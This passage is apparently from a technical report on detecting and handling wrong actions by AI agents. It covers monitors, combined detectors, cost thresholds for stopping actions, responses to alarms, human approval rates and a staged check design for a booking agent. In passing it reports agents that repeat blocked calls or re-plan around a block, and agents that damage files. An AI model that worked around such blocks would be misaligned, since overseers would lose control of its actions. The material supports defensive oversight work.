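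The estimate can also be too high. If one detector mainly checks amounts and the other mainly checks dates, they will find few of the same errors, even if each is thorough in its own area. If they have no finds in common, the formula divides by zero. When detectors use similar evidence, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum and also audit a random sample.

### Comparing abstention with chance

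Some detectors make the agent abstain when they raise an alarm, and the operator then counts the remaining wrong answers. That number falls even if the detector raises alarms at random. For example, if an agent gets half its answers wrong and abstains on a random 40% of all tasks, wrong answers drop from 50% of tasks to 30%. A drop is evidence that the detector works only if it is larger than random abstention at the same rate would produce.

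Gurram made this comparison for a monitor that reads an agent's log without calling a model. The monitor makes the agent abstain after a second failed call, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. On 600 tasks, it withheld 33.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of all tasks. Withholding the same share at random would have cut them to 37.1% (55.8% × 0.665). So about 19 points of the 23-point improvement came from answering less often, and only about four came from choosing which answers to withhold.

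The failed-call rule accounted for those four points. Without the monitor, the agent gave wrong answers on 85% of the tasks this rule stopped. It did so on only 24% of the tasks the number rule stopped, well below the overall error rate, partly because that rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported figures. With Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor did worse than chance. It cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 31.3%, but abstaining at random would have cut them to 24.7%.

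Even the four points depend on how the answers were scored. The original labels came from a program that looked for words from a reference text in the agent's answer. Gurram rescored 475 of the GPT-4o-mini tasks by checking the calls, the final state and the values in each answer. The monitor had abstained on 186 of these tasks. When the agent ran without the monitor, it got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had abstained at random. Variation between runs may explain some of that shortfall, but the rescored results give no evidence that the monitor picks out wrong answers.

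The failed-call rule also failed a test with planted errors. In 374 runs, Gurram replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as another city or another patient's number. The rule fired on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the change, because the altered calls ran normally and produced no errors for it to count.

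## Combining the checks and deciding what an alarm does

Gurram's failed-call rule missed the planted wrong values because they didn't change any of the rule's inputs. Any detector can fail this way, so before combining detectors, an operator needs to know which errors show up in each one's inputs.

### Matching methods to errors

In the table below, "tested" means somebody has measured the method on errors of that kind, whether or not it did well. "Mixed" means the only measurements combine several kinds of error. "Inferred" means the method should have the evidence it needs, but the studies described so far didn't test it. "No" means the method lacks that evidence.

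| Method | Wrong target | Wrong amount or scope | Wrong tool | Missing or stale fact | Should have asked or stopped | Action left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | tested | inferred | no | tested | tested | no |
| Agreement check | mixed | mixed | mixed | no | tested | no |
| Review | mixed | mixed | inferred | tested | inferred | tested |
| Re-derivation | inferred | inferred | inferred | tested | inferred | inferred |
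| Outcome check | inferred | inferred | inferred | tested | no | tested |
| Anomaly detector | no | inferred, if extreme | tested, if out of place | inferred | mixed | tested |

Several entries depend on how the harness uses the method. A state check needs a request that code can read. Review and re-derivation catch omissions only if they run at the end of a turn. An outcome check needs an expected change that comes from the request.

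In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and assess which controls could have caught each error. Claude judged that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, a task description fixed at the start 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place to test those judgements. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks, so the order could differ for bookings.

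Their data suggest why a reviewer needs the whole trajectory. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of those runs.

### Cost, delay and access

| Method | Extra work for each write | Measured time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | A few database reads | 2.55 ms for a shell command (Althoubi) | Records, and the request in structured form |
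| Token probabilities | Almost none | None reported | The model's token probabilities |
| Agreement check | Perhaps ten more calls from the model | About 3 hours for ten samples, against 40 minutes for the original calls (Ye and colleagues) | Any model |
| Review | At least one model call | 600 ms for a plan (Advani) | Request, call, records and earlier lookups |
| Re-derivation | A second attempt with its own lookups | 36 seconds, against 17 for one attempt (Tao and Yin) | Request, and read access to the records |
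| Outcome check | Reads before and after the write | None reported | Records, and a log of who changed what |
| Anomaly detector | One pass through a small model | 32 ms for a plan (Advani) | Past runs; some versions need the model's internal activity |

These times come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. Althoubi's checker also takes up to about three seconds to read a program's help pages the first time it encounters that program. A sensible arrangement is to run the state checks on every write and the second solver only on writes that could do serious damage.

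### Why the scores can't be ranked

Althoubi's command checker has a recall of 95.8%, and the summed token score in Ye and colleagues' tests has an AUROC of 0.76. These figures don't show that the command checker is the better detector, because it detects commands that can't run as written, while the token score is used to detect calls that don't match a reference answer.

Even results on the same measure don't transfer between settings, because an AUROC changes with the mix of tasks. The effect of blocking an action also depends on the tasks. Yu and colleagues found that policy rules made an airline agent more consistent. The share of tasks it got right on all five attempts, divided by its single-attempt success rate, rose from 0.51 without the rules to 0.67 with them. In other simulated workplaces, where ordinary requests look much like the attacks the rules were meant to stop, similar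 rules lowered the success rate by up to 76 percentage points.

A fair comparison runs every detector on the same actions, as Bhandari and Lingthep did for probes, token entropy, token log-probability and repeated sampling. Their ranking excludes every case where the agent failed to make a needed call, because those cases contain no call tokens to score.

### Two detectors and 10,000 writes

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes and 1% of them are wrong. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 wrong writes and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Its precision is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%.

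We can add a second detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and assume that the two make errors independently. The harness can act when both raise an alarm or when either does.

```
both:    wrong    90 × 0.80                = 72
         correct  990 × 0.05               = 49.5

either:  wrong    100 × (1 - 0.10 × 0.20)  = 98
         correct  9,900 × (1 - 0.90 × 0.95) = 1,435.5
```

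Requiring both checks to flag a write raises precision to 59% but misses 28 wrong writes. Requiring only one to flag it misses just 2 but sets off alarms on about 1,436 correct writes. False alarms add up quickly when a harness has many checks. Ten independent checks that each stop 1% of correct writes would together stop 9.6% of them.

Both results assume that the two detectors make errors independently. Suppose the first detector's 10 misses are all among the second's 20, and half of the second's false alarms are on writes the first also flagged.

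| | Wrong writes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, independent | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Both, with shared mistakes | 80 | 248 | 24% |
| Either, independent | 98 | 1,436 | 6.4% |
| Either, with shared mistakes | 90 | 1,238 | 6.8% |

When the two detectors share mistakes, acting on either alarm catches no more wrong writes than the first detector alone. Requiring both alarms catches a few more than before, but precision falls by more than half because the same correct writes now set off both.

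For example, in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, it swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through the classifier that its coding agent uses to block actions. The two-by-two table can be calculated from the published totals.

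| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% and the people caught 13.6%. If their misses were independent, the people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught 6. Using both would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gap between the classifier and the people could be smaller in real use, because Anthropic was testing its own product and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own files.

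More model judges don't solve the problem by themselves. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models on a labelling task. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

```
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that choosing models from different families didn't remove the shared errors.

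### When stopping an action is worth it

A precision of 8.3% sounds poor, but whether it is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss that stopping it would avoid, and *C* the cost of stopping it for a check. Letting the action run costs *p* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs *C*, so the harness should stop the action when

```
p × L > C,   that is, when   p > C / L
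```

If an error would lose $500, a $2 check is worth running when the chance of error is above 0.4%. If the error would lose only $5, the threshold rises to 40%. When the first detector raises an alarm, the chance of error is 8.3%, which justifies the check for the $500 action but not for the $5 one.

The next table applies this to all 10,000 writes, with independent detectors that cost nothing to run. Each total is the cost of the checks plus the losses from wrong writes that nobody checked.

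| Writes that get the 2-dollar check | Number checked | Wrong writes missed | Total cost if a mistake costs $500 | Total cost if a mistake costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Flagged by both | 122 | 28 | $14,243 | $383 |
| Flagged by the first | 1,080 | 10 | $7,160 | $2,210 |
| Flagged by either | 1,534 | 2 | $4,067 | $3,077 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

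Of the three options that use detectors, the least precise is the best choice for the expensive mistake and the most precise is the best choice for the cheap one, where most single-detector alarms aren't worth reviewing. If the detectors share their mistakes as in the earlier example, accepting either alarm costs $7,655 for the expensive mistake, more than using the first detector alone.

The threshold can also show when no detector is good enough to decide which writes to skip. Among the writes the first detector doesn't flag, 0.11% are wrong. If a mistake cost 5,000 dollars, the threshold would be 0.04%, so if that were the only detector, checking every write would cost less than skipping the ones it doesn't flag.

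The rule depends on several assumptions. The estimate of *p* must be accurate, which a model's stated confidence usually isn't. An operator can instead use the measured precision of a group of alarms, provided the mix of requests stays the same. The rule also assumes that the check costs the same whether or not the action was correct, but delaying a correct booking could lose the fare. It uses average losses in money, which suits thousands of small refunds better than one deletion that could close a company. Finally, it assumes that the check always finds the mistake. If the check catches only a share *r* of wrong actions, the threshold becomes *C* / (*r* × *L*).

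### What to do when an alarm sounds

| Response | Cost when the alarm is false | What can go wrong when it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | The agent may never complete a correct action | The agent repeats the call or finds another wrong one |
| Warn the agent | Very little | The agent goes ahead anyway |
| Ask the customer | One question | She says yes without reading it |
| Delay the action | A wait | Nobody looks before the wait ends, or the records change |
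| Let it run and undo it | Nothing, if nobody reverses it | Somebody has already relied on the change |

Whether to block or warn should depend on how often the check is wrong. Althoubi's suggested design blocks a shell command only if it fails one of the two tests that raised no false alarms, which check for grammar errors and missing programs. If an option is missing from the help pages, the design only warns the agent. A version of this option check that ignores the most ambiguous options gives warnings on 7.0% of valid commands.

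Dip and colleagues quantify the same idea by estimating a rule's false-alarm rate. If a rule learned from past results held in all *n* clean examples, the estimate is 1 / (*n* + 2). SilentGuard withholds a result when the estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples, and otherwise only warns. It treats an exact identity as having a false-alarm rate of zero. Warnings alone hardly changed what their agents reported, so a warning is best kept for cases where ignoring it would do little harm.

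Blocking a call doesn't correct the false belief behind it. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem in 29 of 95 runs, but none of the responses completely removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief, and the problem returned in another form. The reason given with a block should therefore state the fact that the agent got wrong, such as the date of the booking. The system should also limit retries. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

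Delaying an action gives people time to notice a mistake, but the records may change in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues simulated an agent working while four other programs changed the same data. When nothing checked the data again before the write, unsafe writes rose from 3.0% to 25.8% as the gap between the agent's read and its write grew from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. If approval takes a minute, the data needs to be checked again at the moment of the write.

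Undoing wrong actions lets correct ones go through without interruption, but restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures Wang and colleagues studied. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. None of those failures had damaged an outside system, which would have made recovery even harder.

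### Citigroup's mistaken order

A human error in May 2022 shows what happens when some controls block and others only warn. A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a collection of shares, called a basket, worth 58 million dollars. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Every field held a valid number, but the mistake created 349 orders worth 444 billion dollars.

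The trader did check the size, but in the wrong field. That field multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, says in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click without reading the list.

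| Control | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order, including one of $2 billion | Hard block | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Limit of $100 million on the whole basket | Soft block | Overridden; missing market data meant it couldn't show the total |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | Question | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Block | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
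| Automatic limits during trading | Suspension | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Warning to another team | That team didn't escalate them |

The trading program was designed to sell in small portions over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed an impossible figure in a separate system for measuring risk and cancelled the order fourteen minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares, and it lost 48 million dollars. The two regulators fined it about 62 million pounds in total.

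The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The London desk had hard limits only on individual orders, so most of the orders passed even though their total was far too large. An airline that limits each refund but not the total has the same gap.

A 4-billion-dollar limit wouldn't catch a more ordinary mistake, though. If the trader had ordered 580 million dollars' worth instead of 58 million, the only check on the total would have been the overridable warning at 100 million. To block that order, the system would have to compare it with the amount the trader meant to sell.

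People monitoring warnings can also miss the important ones when there are too many. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed a colleague about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

### How carefully people approve

People supervising AI agents also have to review many requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a few important decisions than at many small ones. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

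People also overestimate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem approved without close review more often than the others did, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents.

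*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a valid-but-wrong action. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the missed cases for which they gave a rating.

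A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Expert supervisors also miss many errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human supervisor detected 12% to 26% of the analysis agents' errors, depending on the experiment.

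The content of an approval request may matter as much as who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80, and in 31 the request showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what it would do to the files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which list the exact changes to a file, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with people checking better when they can see an action's effect.

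If asking a person costs 2 dollars, a mistake costs 500, and the person catches 13.6% of wrong actions (*r* = 0.136), asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 2.9%, compared with 0.4% if the person caught every wrong action. Asking about every write also lowers *r* because the questions become so frequent. Human approval works best for a small number of writes that other checks have flagged or that nobody can reverse.

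### A set of checks for the booking agent

Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the airline $500 and a wrong meal preference costs $5. A second solver costs 10 cents per write, and each mismatch leads to a question that costs $2. If 1% of 10,000 writes are wrong, and the solver catches 60% of those and falsely flags 3% of the correct ones, the solver and the questions cost about $1,700 in total. They prevent up to $30,000 of losses if the writes are cancellations, but only $300 if they are meal preferences. The airline therefore runs the full set of checks on cancellations and only the state checks on meal preferences.

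| Stage | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The customer picks the flight from a list, or a model extracts the date from her message | Ask which flight she means |
| 2. Proposed call | Schema, access limited to her own bookings, fare and timing rules | Block, and state the reason |
| 3. Target | The date in the request matches the date of the booking | Block, and give both dates |
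| 4. Second solver | A different model works out the call with its own lookups | Ask the customer |
| 5. Confirmation | The harness writes out from the records which flight will go and which will stay | Stop if she says no |
| 6. Write | The database cancels only if the date and status are unchanged | Start again from stage 3 |
| 7. Result | The harness compares the records with the confirmed change, and the booking system messages the customer | Restore the booking while the seat is on hold |
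| 8. End of conversation | Every promised refund appears in the payment provider's records | Alert a member of staff |
| 9. Audit | A person reads a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm | Correct the error and add a check |

The customer writes "cancel my flight on Thursday and keep the one on Friday", and the agent proposes to cancel PL9C2W, the booking for Friday, 11 December. The call passes stage 2. If she picked Thursday from a list, stage 3 blocks the call because the booking is for a different day. If a model extracted the date from her message and made the same mistake as the agent, the dates match and the call passes.

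At stage 4, the second solver works out its own call before the agent asks for confirmation. If it returns RX4T7L, the harness asks the customer which flight she means. If it also misreads her message, the error reaches stage 5, where she sees:

```
Cancel: Friday 11 December, Boston to Chicago
Keep:   Thursday 10 December, Boston to Chicago
```

She may click "yes" without reading it. The message at stage 7 gives her another chance while the airline holds the seat for ten minutes, but someone who skipped the first message may well skip the second.

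If the two dates are swapped in the booking table, stages 3 to 7 all read the wrong date, and the confirmation shows the customer what she expects to see. Only a separate source, such as the issued ticket, would expose the error, so the auditor at stage 9 should check that source too.
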